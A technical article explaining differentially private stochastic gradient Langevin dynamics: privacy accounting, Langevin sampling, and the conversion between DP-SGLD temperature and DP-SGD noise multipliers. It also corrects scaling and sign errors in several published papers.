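# Differentially private stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for deep networks

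## Differential privacy, Langevin sampling and DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (DP-SGLD) is a method for training neural networks that adds Gaussian noise to every weight update. The noise makes the trained weights an approximate random sample from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over networks given the data. The spread of that distribution indicates how uncertain the model's predictions are. The noise also limits how much anyone who sees the weights can learn about one person in the training data. The first use of noise comes from computational statistics and the second from cryptography, and each field has its own rule for how much to add.

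Training sets often contain medical records, messages or photographs. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, cite an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. They assume a strong attacker who knows the training procedure and the model's parameters, and who may even control the rest of the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised algorithm. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

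Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which protects very little in the worst case. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, considers ε near 1 and δ of at most one in a million sensible. Abadi and colleagues prefer δ smaller than one over the number of records.

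Two definitions of "neighbouring" datasets are common. Under add/remove adjacency, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replacement adjacency, both datasets have n records and differ in one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm that is (ε, δ)-private under add/remove is, as Steinke shows, (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private under replacement. An algorithm with ε = 1 under add/remove may therefore guarantee only ε = 2 under replacement, so a reported ε is incomplete without its adjacency. Abadi and colleagues use add/remove, while Ge, Huang and Wu (2026) use replacement in *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*.

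The amount of noise an algorithm needs depends on its sensitivity. The sensitivity Δ of a function f is the largest distance ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbouring pairs. If f sums one vector per person, each of length at most C, then adding or removing a person moves the sum by at most C. Replacing a person can move it by as much as 2C, because the new vector may point the opposite way from the old one.

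The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus normal noise with standard deviation σΔ in every coordinate, where Δ is the L2 sensitivity of f. For a sum of per-example gradients clipped to norm C, Δ equals C under add/remove adjacency, and σ is the noise multiplier reported in papers on private training. Under replacement adjacency, the sensitivity is 2C, so the same noise is half as large relative to it.

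To see what the noise buys, consider the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and under D′. A large positive value means strong evidence that the data were D. For the Gaussian mechanism at full sensitivity this loss is itself normally distributed, with mean 1/(2σ²) and variance 1/σ². A normal variable has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise can never satisfy the definition with δ = 0. Steinke derives the exact trade-off instead:

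δ = Φ̄(εσ − 1/(2σ)) − e^ε · Φ̄(εσ + 1/(2σ)),

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Many papers still use an older sufficient condition, σ ≥ √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε for ε below 1, which is simpler and asks for more noise than necessary.

### Many steps, random batches

Training consists of thousands of noisy releases, one per update, and their privacy losses add up. The simplest accounting rule, basic composition, sums the ε values and sums the δ values. The resulting bound is valid but pessimistic, because it allows for every step leaking as much as possible, which is extremely rare when the noise is independent. For k Gaussian releases with noise multiplier σ, the privacy losses are normal variables whose means and variances add, so the whole sequence leaks exactly as much as one release with multiplier σ/√k. A hundred releases therefore need ten times the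 noise to match the privacy of one, whereas under basic composition the figure would be closer to a hundred times.

Random batches reduce the loss further. Suppose that each record enters a batch independently with probability q, that a private step then runs on the batch, and that the attacker never learns who was in it. Let a be the probability of some outcome when a given person is absent from the dataset. If the person is present, the batch still misses them with probability 1 − q, and the probability of the outcome is then a, exactly as before. With probability q the batch includes them, and the outcome has probability at most e^ε·a + δ. Averaging the two cases gives

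(1 − q)a + q(e^ε·a + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))·a + qδ.

The sampled step is therefore (ε′, δ′)-private with ε′ = log(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = qδ. The inequality in the other direction follows similarly. For small ε, ε′ is roughly qε. This argument applies to add/remove adjacency. Fixed-size batches need replacement adjacency, because leaving one person out means drawing someone else in their place.

Our own example uses σ = 4 and q = 0.01. On the full data, one release at ε = 1 has δ = Φ̄(3.875) − e·Φ̄(4.125) = 5.33 × 10⁻⁵ − 5.04 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. The older condition would require σ of about 5.1 for the same ε and δ. Sampling lowers ε to log(1 + 0.01 × 1.718) = 0.0170 and δ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁸. We get the first four rows below by multiplication. Abadi and colleagues report the last two for the same σ and q.

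| Releases | Accounting | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full data | exact Gaussian formula | 1.00 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1, sampled batch | subsampling formula | 0.017 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100, sampled | basic composition | 1.70 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000, sampled | basic composition | 170 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000, sampled | strong composition | 9.34 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000, sampled | moments accountant | 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ |

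The last three rows use the same training run and differ only in the proof. This is why the choice of privacy accountant, the method for adding up the privacy losses, matters so much in practice.

### The posterior and the Langevin diffusion

The other half of DP-SGLD starts from Bayes' rule. Let w be the vector of all the network's weights, p(w) a prior distribution over them, and p(xᵢ | w) the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights w assigns to example xᵢ. The posterior is proportional to p(w) · ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | w). Its negative logarithm, up to a constant, is

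U(w) = r(w) + Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w), with r(w) = −log p(w) and ℓᵢ(w) = −log p(xᵢ | w).

U is the usual training objective, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and r is the regulariser. A Gaussian prior, for instance, gives the standard squared penalty on the weights. Ordinary training looks for one w that makes U small. A Bayesian instead draws many w from the density proportional to exp(−U(w)) and averages their predictions. Where the data do not determine the answer, the sampled networks give different predictions, which makes the average less confident.

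Adding a temperature T generalises the target to exp(−U(w)/T), which is the ordinary posterior at T = 1. Lower temperatures concentrate the distribution around the best-fitting weights, and higher ones flatten it.

No formula exists for drawing directly from such a density when w describes a network. The Langevin diffusion offers an indirect way. It is a random motion in continuous time,

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dW,

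in which W is Brownian motion. The weights drift downhill on U while noise of variance 2T per unit of time shakes each coordinate. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, state without proof that the equilibrium of this motion at T = 1 is the posterior. A short derivation of our own covers every T. Let p(w, t) be the density of the moving weights at time t. It obeys the Fokker–Planck equation, which expresses conservation of probability:

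∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇U − T∇p.

The first term of the flow J is the downhill drift, and the second is diffusion from high-density regions to low-density ones. For p = exp(−U/T)/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one, the chain rule gives ∇p = −p∇U/T. Hence −T∇p = p∇U, and J = −p∇U + p∇U = 0. Drift and diffusion cancel at every point, so the density does not change over time. This argument requires Z to be finite, which a Gaussian prior ensures for the usual non-negative losses.

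A computer has to take finite steps. The Euler–Maruyama method holds the gradient fixed over a short time h:

w ← w − h∇U(w) + √(2Th) ξ, with ξ standard normal.

The noise has standard deviation proportional to √h while the drift is proportional to h, and this mismatch explains the peculiarities of the learning rate in DP-SGLD. Finite steps also introduce an error. For a one-dimensional bowl U = λw²/2, the correct variance is T/λ. We calculated the variance v of the discrete version by solving v = (1 − hλ)²v + 2Th, which gives v = T/(λ(1 − hλ/2)). With hλ = 0.1 the variance is about 5% too large, and once hλ reaches 2 the samples have no stationary distribution.

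### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Each such step needs the gradient over all n examples. Welling and Teh replaced it with an estimate from a random batch S of B examples, just as ordinary stochastic gradient descent does. U is a sum over the data, whereas deep-learning software usually averages the loss, so it is convenient to write η = nh for the learning rate on the averaged gradient. The update of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is then

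w ← w − η[(1/B) Σ_{i∈S} ∇ℓᵢ(w) + (1/n)∇r(w)] + √(2Tη/n) ξ.

Batch sampling adds noise that the diffusion does not account for, so Welling and Teh shrank the step size during training. If V is the variance of the individual examples' gradients in some direction, batch sampling contributes variance η²V/B to each step and the injected noise contributes 2Tη/n. The ratio of these variances is ηnV/(2TB), which goes to zero with η. Early in training, when steps are large, batch noise dominates and the algorithm behaves like ordinary optimisation. Later, the injected noise dominates and the algorithm acts as a sampler. For convergence, they required the step sizes to have an infinite sum, so that the weights can travel any distance, and their squares to have a finite sum. Older samplers correct discretisation error with an accept-or-reject test that needs a pass over the whole dataset. Shrinking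 the steps also let Welling and Teh drop this test.

Welling and Teh tested SGLD on small problems. In one, with two parameters and 100 data points, SGLD recovered a posterior with two separate peaks using batches of one and 10,000 passes over the data. In another, a logistic regression on 32,561 records with 123 features, test accuracy settled within a single pass. Welling and Teh wrote that the method is no "silver bullet". They estimated that, at the step size where proper sampling begins, crossing the posterior once takes about as many steps as a full pass over the data. The sampler also explores more slowly as the steps get smaller.

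The constants in the update differ between papers. Welling and Teh multiply the summed gradient by half the step size and add noise with variance equal to the full step size, which gives T = 1. Several later papers dropped the half. With step η on the summed gradient and noise variance η, the rule above gives T = 1/2, so the sampler targets the square of the posterior density.

### DP-SGD

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in its now standard form in 2016, has no Bayesian motive. One could in principle train normally and add noise to the finished weights. The difficulty, as they explain, is that nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move the final weights of a deep network, and noise for the worst case would ruin the model. They protect each gradient instead:

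```
for k = 1, …, K: put each example in S independently, with probability q = B/n
    gᵢ ← ∇ℓᵢ(w)                            for every i in S
    gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)               for every i in S
    g  ← (1/B) · (Σ_{i∈S} gᵢ + N(0, σ²C²I))
    w  ← w − η·g
```

The third line clips the gradients by shortening any longer than C to length C. The sum in the fourth line then has sensitivity C under add/remove adjacency, so each iteration is a Gaussian mechanism on a random batch, and the results on subsampling and composition apply. These results cover all K weight vectors, both intermediate and final.

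DP-SGD works on any network that yields per-example gradients and has become the standard method of private deep learning. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists drawbacks of DP-SGD including the time and memory that per-example gradients require, strong sensitivity to settings such as C, σ, the learning rate and the batch size, and an often significant loss of accuracy.

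DP-SGD closely resembles SGLD. Both compute a batch gradient, add isotropic Gaussian noise and take a step. But in DP-SGD the user chooses σ freely, and the noise that reaches the weights has standard deviation ησC/B, which is proportional to η. In SGLD, the temperature and learning rate fix the standard deviation at √(2Tη/n), which is proportional to √η.

### Privacy from posterior sampling

The resemblance was one reason to hope that SGLD might protect privacy without extra noise. Heller and Fetaya (2021), in *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?*, give another reason, which is that SGLD returns an approximate draw from the posterior, and a draw from the posterior can itself be private. If either idea worked, practitioners who used SGLD for uncertainty estimates would also get a privacy guarantee.

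Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved theorems for both ideas. For the posterior draw, they showed that if |log p(x | w)| ≤ M for every possible record x and every weight vector w, then releasing one exact sample from the posterior is 4M-differentially private, with δ = 0, for any prior. Replacing record x with x′ multiplies the likelihood product at any w by p(x′ | w)/p(x | w), which is at most e^{2M}. The normalising constant is an average of such products, so it also changes by a factor of at most e^{2M}. The posterior density at w therefore changes by a factor of at most e^{4M}.

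If 4M exceeds the privacy budget, Wang and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood and the log-prior by ε/(4M) before sampling. This is the same as sampling at temperature T = 4M/ε, so a higher temperature gives stronger privacy but less precise estimates. In regular models with few parameters, a single draw at temperature T has 1 + T times the variance of the best estimator, or twice the variance for the ordinary posterior, where T = 1. With M = 1 and a target of ε = 0.5, for example, T is 8 and the variance is nine times that of the best estimator. Each further draw uses another ε of the privacy budget.

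Exact draws from the posterior are rarely available. Wang and colleagues show that a sampler whose output distribution lies within L₁ distance δ of a private target is (ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private. SGLD gets this guarantee from the posterior only when it has very nearly converged, and Heller and Fetaya later constructed a case where its privacy loss is severe before that point.

Their second theorem treats every SGLD step as a Gaussian mechanism and does not rely on the posterior. It assumes that no single example's gradient has norm greater than a constant L, so replacing one record moves the summed batch gradient by at most 2L. A step of size η multiplies that difference by η, so the noise variance that privacy requires is proportional to η², whereas Langevin noise has variance proportional to η. Below some step size, the Langevin noise exceeds what privacy requires, and plain SGLD is private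 without modification. Above that step size, their algorithm adds noise with the variance that privacy requires. The guarantee covers the whole sequence of weights and holds at every step, whether or not the chain has converged.

The experimental results were mixed. In private logistic regression on two public datasets, with 4,177 and 32,561 records, one posterior draw was clearly more accurate than objective perturbation, a leading method at the time. But private SGLD from an ordinary starting point often did no better than adding noise to a trained model. The paper attributes this to the constants in its proof, whose product with the logarithmic terms could reach a few thousand. Later privacy accounting methods have removed much of this disadvantage.

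### Why deep networks break the assumptions

The assumptions are harder to fix. Both bounds must hold for every record and every weight vector that the algorithm might visit. Wang and colleagues call boundedness standard in the privacy literature and suggest rescaling the data or discarding very large data points. These steps limit the size of the data x, but in a deep network the problem comes from the weights w.

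If a two-class classifier gets an example wrong, with the correct class trailing by a margin m in the network's raw output, the loss on that example is log(1 + e^m), which is larger than m. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles m, and this can be repeated indefinitely. A Gaussian prior makes such large weights improbable but still gives them positive density, so no finite M bounds the loss. Gradients are unbounded too. In the smallest two-layer network, f(x) = a·b·x, the derivative with respect to a is b·x, which grows without limit as b grows, for any nonzero x. The theorem doesn't apply when its assumption fails, but that failure doesn't prove that a posterior draw leaks. The problem isn't specific to deep networks, since the squared-error loss of plain linear regression is also unbounded.

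One could force a bound by modifying the model, for example by never letting a classifier assign any class a probability below 0.001. Then M = log 1000 ≈ 6.9, and the theorem gives ε = 4M ≈ 27.6. Since log-probabilities are never positive, each of the two factors in the proof is at most e^M, which improves this to 13.8. By our calculation, even this heavily restricted classifier gets no useful guarantee from an ordinary posterior draw, and reaching ε = 1 would take a temperature of about 14.

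A simpler way to satisfy the step-by-step theorem is to clip each example's gradient and replace L with C. Abadi and colleagues had adopted clipping because deep-network gradients have no known bound in advance. *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (2021) applies it to SGLD, as do Ge and colleagues. The Gaussian-mechanism argument then holds for any network, but the Bayesian argument does not carry over, because the derivation of exp(−U/T) relies on the gradient of U, and a clipped gradient is in general no longer that gradient. Heller and Fetaya consider this change serious enough that they decline to call the clipped algorithm SGLD.

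## Writing the algorithm and converting it to DP-SGD

Whatever one calls it, the clipped algorithm differs from SGLD by one line of code. With η multiplying the averaged batch gradient, DP-SGLD is:

```
choose n, B, C, T, K, the prior and every η without looking at the data
start from weights w that do not depend on the data
for k = 1, …, K: put each example in S independently, with probability q = B/n
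    gᵢ ← ∇ℓᵢ(w)                            for every i in S
    gᵢ ← gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C)               for every i in S
    draw ξ from N(0, I)
    w  ← w − η·[(1/B)·Σ_{i∈S} gᵢ + (1/n)·∇r(w)] + √(2Tη/n)·ξ
```

The noise in the last line has variance 2ηT/n in every coordinate. Without the clipping line, this is SGLD at temperature T.

B is the planned batch size. The actual number of examples in S varies from step to step, with a standard deviation of about 16 when n = 60,000 and B = 256. Dividing by the actual number would let one person's presence rescale everybody else's gradient, so bounding the sensitivity of the sum would no longer be enough to establish the privacy guarantee. The dataset size n raises a similar problem under add/remove adjacency, where neighbouring datasets have different sizes. The usual solution is to announce n in advance as a public constant and use that value in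 both the noise and the prior term for either dataset.

The loss ℓᵢ has to be the unscaled negative log-likelihood of one example, or T loses its meaning. For a classifier, this is the ordinary cross-entropy with natural logarithms. For regression with Gaussian errors of variance v, it is (y − f(x))²/(2v), so using the plain squared error amounts to assuming v = 1/2, regardless of the data.

To make predictions, the user keeps several weight vectors from late in training and averages their outputs. Zhang, Bu and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability*, kept the last 100. The step-by-step guarantee already covers all K vectors, so keeping more of them takes more memory but doesn't weaken privacy. However, consecutive vectors are only one step apart, so 100 of them contain much less information about the posterior than 100 independent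 draws would.

### Why the prior needs no clipping

The term ∇r(w)/n enters the update unclipped. The privacy analysis assumes that the attacker knows w before the step begins, and anyone who knows w and the prior can compute ∇r(w). The new weights are therefore a fixed function of the old weights and the noisy gradient sum, and only that sum is computed from the data in this step. Wang and colleagues call the general rule "postprocessing immunity", meaning that anything computed from the output of an (ε, δ)-private algorithm, without going back to the data, is also (ε, δ)-private. Clipping the prior's gradient would distort the prior without improving privacy. This argument fails if the prior was fitted to the same private records.

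A Gaussian prior with standard deviation s has r(w) = ‖w‖²/(2s²) and ∇r(w) = w/s². The prior term multiplies the weights by 1 − η/(ns²) at every step, which is ordinary weight decay with coefficient 1/(ns²). Ge and colleagues get the same kind of shrinkage factor when they add a squared penalty to their version of the algorithm.

The division by n is easy to forget. Zhang and colleagues used s = 0.1 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. By our calculation, the right weight-decay coefficient is 100/60,000 ≈ 0.0017. Someone who forgot the n would enter 100, and at η = 0.6 each step would multiply the weights by 1 − 60 = −59. That mistake is easy to notice. A less obvious mistake is to add the penalty to each example's loss, so that clipping shortens the prior's gradient along with the example's. The result is still private, but the prior's effect on the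 weights then varies with the amount of clipping. Applying weight decay in the update step, after clipping, avoids this problem.

### The equivalent noise multiplier

Software for private training usually asks for a noise multiplier σ and has no setting for temperature. To find the σ that corresponds to a DP-SGLD run, write out both updates and compare the noise. Leaving out the prior, which is the same on both sides once the weight decay is set correctly, DP-SGD makes the step

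w ← w − (η/B) Σ gᵢ − (ησC/B) ξ,

and DP-SGLD makes the step

w ← w − (η/B) Σ gᵢ + √(2Tη/n) ξ.

The gradient terms already agree. The sign in front of ξ is irrelevant, because a centred normal vector has the same distribution as its negative. The two updates are therefore identical in distribution exactly when the standard deviations match:

ησC/B = √(2Tη/n).

Multiplying both sides by B/(ηC) gives

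σ = (B/C) · √(2Tη/n)/η = (B/C) · √(2T/(nη)).

For example, if n = 60,000, B = 256, C = 1, η = 0.6 and T = 1/2, then nη = 36,000 and 2T = 1, so √(2T/(nη)) = 1/189.7 = 0.00527 and σ = 256 × 0.00527 ≈ 1.35. We can check this by comparing the noise added to the weights. Its standard deviation is √(0.6/60,000) = 0.00316 in the Langevin update and 0.6 × 1.35/256 = 0.00316 in DP-SGD with σ = 1.35.

C appears in the formula for σ but doesn't affect the noise added to the weights. In this example, C = 0.5 gives σ = 2.70 and C = 5 gives σ = 0.27, but the weights receive noise of 0.00316 per coordinate in all three runs. A larger C lets one person's gradient push the weights further relative to that noise. In DP-SGD, by contrast, the user fixes σ, so a larger C adds more noise.

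The noise multiplier σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the learning rate η, so cutting η to a quarter doubles σ. A DP-SGLD run with a decaying learning rate therefore needs σ to rise during training, and a library that accepts only one σ for the whole run must be modified to support this.

The formula also assumes plain gradient steps. With momentum m, each noisy gradient keeps moving the weights for many steps, and its total effect is η/(1 − m) times the gradient. In the limit of small steps, the learning rate in the temperature calculation therefore becomes η/(1 − m). By our calculation, a user who sets σ from the formula and leaves momentum at 0.9 runs the sampler at ten times the intended temperature. Momentum does not weaken the privacy guarantee, since it is postprocessing. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale the noise differently in each coordinate, so no single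 temperature describes the result. Zhang and colleagues list free choice of optimiser as an advantage of their other two private Bayesian methods, but leave that entry blank for DP-SGLD.

### The equivalence theorem

Zhang and colleagues proved that every DP-SGLD run is a DP-SGD run with the same clipping norm, a suitable learning rate and regulariser, and one particular σ. The converse holds only for DP-SGD runs with that value of σ. They conclude that DP-SGLD is a sub-class of DP-SGD, and that some ordinary private training may unintentionally give Bayesian uncertainty estimates.

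Their notation uses a learning rate on the summed gradient. Calling it a, their update is

w ← w − a[(n/B) Σ gᵢ + ∇r(w)] + √a ξ.

Matching it to DP-SGD gives η = na from the gradient terms and naσC/B = √a from the noise, hence

σ = B/(nC√a).

The first line of the printed theorem instead has σ = √a·B/(nC), with √a in the numerator, which is a times the correct value. In the case above, a = 0.6/60,000 = 10⁻⁵, so the correct formula gives 1.35 and the printed one gives 0.0000135.

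The error is in the last line of algebra, where the appendix incorrectly solves two matching equations that it set up correctly. The sentence below the theorem and the paper's separate privacy theorem both give the correct form, B/(√(nη)·C). The experiments also agree with it. For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report a = 5 × 10⁻⁶, B = 256 and C = 1.5 over 15 epochs. By our calculation, the correct form gives σ = 256/(60,000 × 0.002236 × 1.5) ≈ 1.27, which reproduces their reported ε of 0.861. The printed formula would give a σ of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

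The slip does real damage in one place, the appendix proof that DP-SGLD converges to a point where the gradient vanishes. Zhang and colleagues claim a convergence rate of K^(−1/4) over K steps if a shrinks like K^(−1/3) and C like K^(−1/6). They take an existing result for DP-SGD, which requires, apart from constants, that

n²a²C²K · (1 + σ²d/B²)

stay fixed as K grows, where d is the number of weights. With the misprinted σ, the second part of this expression is a³dK, and a rate of K^(−1/3) keeps it under control. We repeated the step with the correct σ. The second part becomes adK, so a must shrink as fast as 1/K. To reach the claimed rate, C must then grow like √K, which conflicts with the proof's own assumption that every gradient is longer than C. The published schedule does not follow from the proof. This shouldn't be surprising, because noise at a fixed temperature keeps the weights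 moving around a minimum and never lets them settle in it. The privacy theorem is unaffected.

The statement that only one σ qualifies also deserves a second look. It holds because Zhang and colleagues fix the temperature, at T = 1/2 in their convention. If T is free, the formula for σ can be solved for it:

T = nησ²C²/(2B²).

Any DP-SGD run with plain steps and a constant learning rate thus has a temperature. Zhang and colleagues use σ = 1.3 as the benchmark setting for DP-SGD on MNIST, with η = 0.25, B = 256 and C = 1.5. These values give T = 60,000 × 0.25 × 1.69 × 2.25/(2 × 65,536) ≈ 0.44. DP-SGLD at T = 1/2 with the same learning rate would use σ = 1.39. At these settings, the non-Bayesian benchmark and the Bayesian method are nearly the same algorithm, with noise that differs in size by about 7%.

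DP-SGLD and DP-SGD differ when the learning rate η changes. DP-SGLD keeps the temperature T constant and adjusts σ, whereas DP-SGD usually keeps σ constant, so its temperature changes in proportion to η. In either case, T describes only the noise level, because a run with clipped gradients does not necessarily sample the posterior.

### Conventions in the literature

Papers use the name DP-SGLD for different algorithms. Wang and colleagues used it in 2015 for their method without clipping. *Differential Privacy Guarantees for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2022) uses it for a stochastic form of noisy gradient descent, which it analyzes for settings where only the final model is visible. *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms* (2025) studies "noisy stochastic gradient descent" with an inverse temperature and notes that the sampling literature calls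 this method SGLD.

The safest way to compare papers is to ignore their symbols and read two numbers off the update rule: the total factor η that multiplies the mean clipped gradient, and the standard deviation s of the noise that finally lands on the weights. Setting s equal to ησC/B and to √(2Tη/n) gives both conversions:

σ = sB/(ηC) and T = ns²/(2η).

We applied these two formulas to five papers. Three are by Heller and Fetaya, Ge and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues. The other two are *On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which added clipping to SGLD, and *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (Knolle, Ziller and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an adjustable temperature so that the learning rate would no longer determine the noise. In the table, a is each paper's own step size, "sum"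 is the batch estimate (n/B) Σ gᵢ of the full-data gradient, and "mean" is (1/B) Σ gᵢ.

| Source | Gradient step | Noise variance on the weights | η | T | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heller and Fetaya | a/2 × sum | a | na/2 | 1 | 2B/(nC√a) |
| Zhang and colleagues | a × sum | a | na | 1/2 | B/(nC√a) |
| Li and colleagues | a × mean | a/n | a | 1/2 | B/(C√(na)) |
| Ge and colleagues | a × mean | 2a/γ | a | n/γ | (B/C)√(2/(γa)) |
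| Knolle and colleagues, equations | a × sum | 2aτ | na | τ | (B/(nC))√(2τ/a) |
| Knolle and colleagues, algorithm | a × mean | 2a³τC² | a | na²τC² | B√(2aτ) |

Heller and Fetaya do not clip, so the σ in their row is the value their noise would correspond to if clipping at C were added. They follow Welling and Teh's original scaling, which multiplies the drift term by half the step size. The rows for Knolle and colleagues omit the additional noise they add to each gradient before clipping it.

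Papers may describe the same run with very different numbers. The worked case, with σ = 1.35, has a step size of 0.00001 in the notation of Zhang and colleagues and 0.6 in that of Li and colleagues. Ge and colleagues would write the same case with a step size of 0.6 and γ = 120,000. So a learning rate copied from one paper into another paper's code can be wrong by a factor of n.

Ge and colleagues' parameter γ can also be misread, because they call it the inverse temperature but apply it to the averaged loss. The ordinary posterior therefore corresponds to γ = n, and γ = 1 is n times hotter. In one of their simulations, a sparse linear regression with 1,200 data points, the best of the noise levels they tried under one penalty was 1/γ = 0.3. In the pseudocode's convention, this is T = 1,200 × 0.3 = 360, relative to the loss they used. Such noise may help an optimiser leave a poor region,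 as Ge and colleagues intend, but the resulting weights provide little information about the ordinary posterior.

Ge and colleagues also use batches of fixed size and replacement adjacency, which doubles the sensitivity to 2C. The σ in their row is still the noise divided by C. A common measure of how much one Gaussian release reveals is the number μ for which telling the two datasets apart is as hard as telling a draw of N(0,1) from a draw of N(μ,1). In the worked case, μ is 1/σ = 0.74 with sensitivity C and 2/σ = 1.48 with sensitivity 2C. The per-step parameter in their privacy theorem is C√(2γη)/B in the symbols used here, and substituting their σ shows that this equals 2/σ. A user who puts the σ from the table into an accountant for add/remove adjacency gets a valid number, but for a different guarantee from theirs.

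### Noise variance equal to the step size

Two rows of the table have T = 1/2 because of a missing factor of two. Zhang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues before them, dropped the factor of 1/2 from Welling and Teh's gradient step but kept the noise variance at a. Li and colleagues start from the correct continuous-time equation, with √2 in front of the Brownian motion, but omit the √2 from their algorithm. Their printed update also has a sign error. It subtracts the gradient of the log-likelihood, which would make the data less probable at each step if followed as written.

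A model with one parameter shows what the missing factor does. Suppose there are 100 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and a flat prior. The posterior for θ is normal around the sample mean x̄, with variance 1/100 = 0.01. The full-step version with a = 0.001 and no batch sampling is

θ ← θ − 0.001 × 100(θ − x̄) + √0.001 ξ.

With the full step, each update multiplies the distance from x̄ by 0.9 and adds variance 0.001. The long-run variance v satisfies v = 0.81v + 0.001, so v = 0.0053. With the half step, the multiplier is 0.95, and v = 0.9025v + 0.001 gives v = 0.0103. The half step recovers the posterior variance apart from a small discretisation error, and the full step gives about half of it.

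Setting T = 1/2 squares the posterior density, which amounts to counting every observation twice. It also squares the prior, so a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1 acts like one with standard deviation 0.071. In this example, as the steps become small, an interval that should hold 95% of the posterior probability shrinks by a factor of √2 and holds about 83%. Someone who uses SGLD for its uncertainty estimates gets overconfident ones, and checking the mean doesn't reveal the problem because the mean is correct.

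There are two ways to restore T = 1. In the worked case, doubling the noise variance keeps η at 0.6 and raises σ from 1.35 to 1.91. Halving the gradient step leaves the noise unchanged, lowers η to 0.3 and raises σ to 2.70, but the gradient then moves the weights half as far per step. Both changes raise σ, so each step is more private when the algorithm targets the correct posterior.

The privacy guarantee can still hold despite the missing factor, provided that the accountant receives the noise the program actually adds. But if the code adds noise of variance a after a full step, a user might still compute σ from the formula with T = 1 because the code is documented as sampling from the ordinary posterior. The accountant would then receive 1.91 when the true value is 1.35, and the reported ε would be too low.

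Claims that SGLD is private as it stands also need to be checked against the algorithm. Li and colleagues wrote in their 2017 abstract that a standard sampler "without any modification" could reach state-of-the-art results, but changed this to "with minor modification" in the abstract of the published 2019 version. Their algorithm clips every gradient, and the privacy guarantee for a deep network depends on this clipping.

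### Noise added before the learning rate

The last two rows of the table come from the same paper. In their equations, Knolle and colleagues multiply the gradient by the learning rate α, then add noise of standard deviation √(2ατ) directly to the weights, which is correct SGLD at temperature τ. To build the private algorithm, they replace σ in DP-SGD with √(2ατ). But DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient before multiplying by the learning rate, so the noise that reaches the weights is proportional to α√α instead of the √α that the Langevin equation requires.

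In true SGLD, σ is proportional to 1/√α and grows as the learning rate decays. In the algorithm of Knolle and colleagues it is proportional to √α and shrinks. We compared three rules that all start from the worked case, with σ = 1.35 and T = 1/2, and then cut the learning rate from 0.6 to 0.15:

| Rule | σ at η = 0.6 | σ at η = 0.15 | T at η = 0.6 | T at η = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGLD | 1.35 | 2.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
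| DP-SGD with constant σ | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Knolle and colleagues, algorithm | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.031 |

The σ columns follow from the powers of η just given, and the temperatures follow from T = nησ²C²/(2B²). Under the third rule, the temperature falls as the square of the learning rate, so the run cools even faster than ordinary DP-SGD and ends close to plain optimisation. Knolle and colleagues call for a decaying learning rate because SGLD needs one to converge to the posterior, but in their algorithm the decay moves the noise further from the Langevin level. Something other than sampling at a fixed temperature must therefore explain the better calibration they report.

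The paper is also inconsistent about where the noise is added. Its description of DP-SGD puts the noise inside the batch average, where dividing by B shrinks it, but its algorithm adds the noise after averaging. The noise multiplier is √(2ατ) in the first case and B√(2ατ) in the second, which is 256 times larger in the worked case. To reach σ = 1.35 at α = 0.6, τ has to be about 1.5 with the noise inside the average and about 0.000023 with the noise outside.

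None of this makes the guarantee false, because Knolle and colleagues account for each step with its own noise level and state σ = √(2ατ), the smaller of the two values. If their code followed the printed algorithm, the true privacy loss was lower than the one they calculated. It would be a serious error to add the noise inside the average while the accountant assumes B√(2ατ), because the accountant would then understate the privacy loss. Using the rising σ of true SGLD to account for code that follows the third rule would also understate it. In the example, the accountant would assume a multiplier of 2.70 at the lower learning rate while the code supplied 0.67, a quarter of the noise the guarantee depends on.

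## Clipping the gradient of each example

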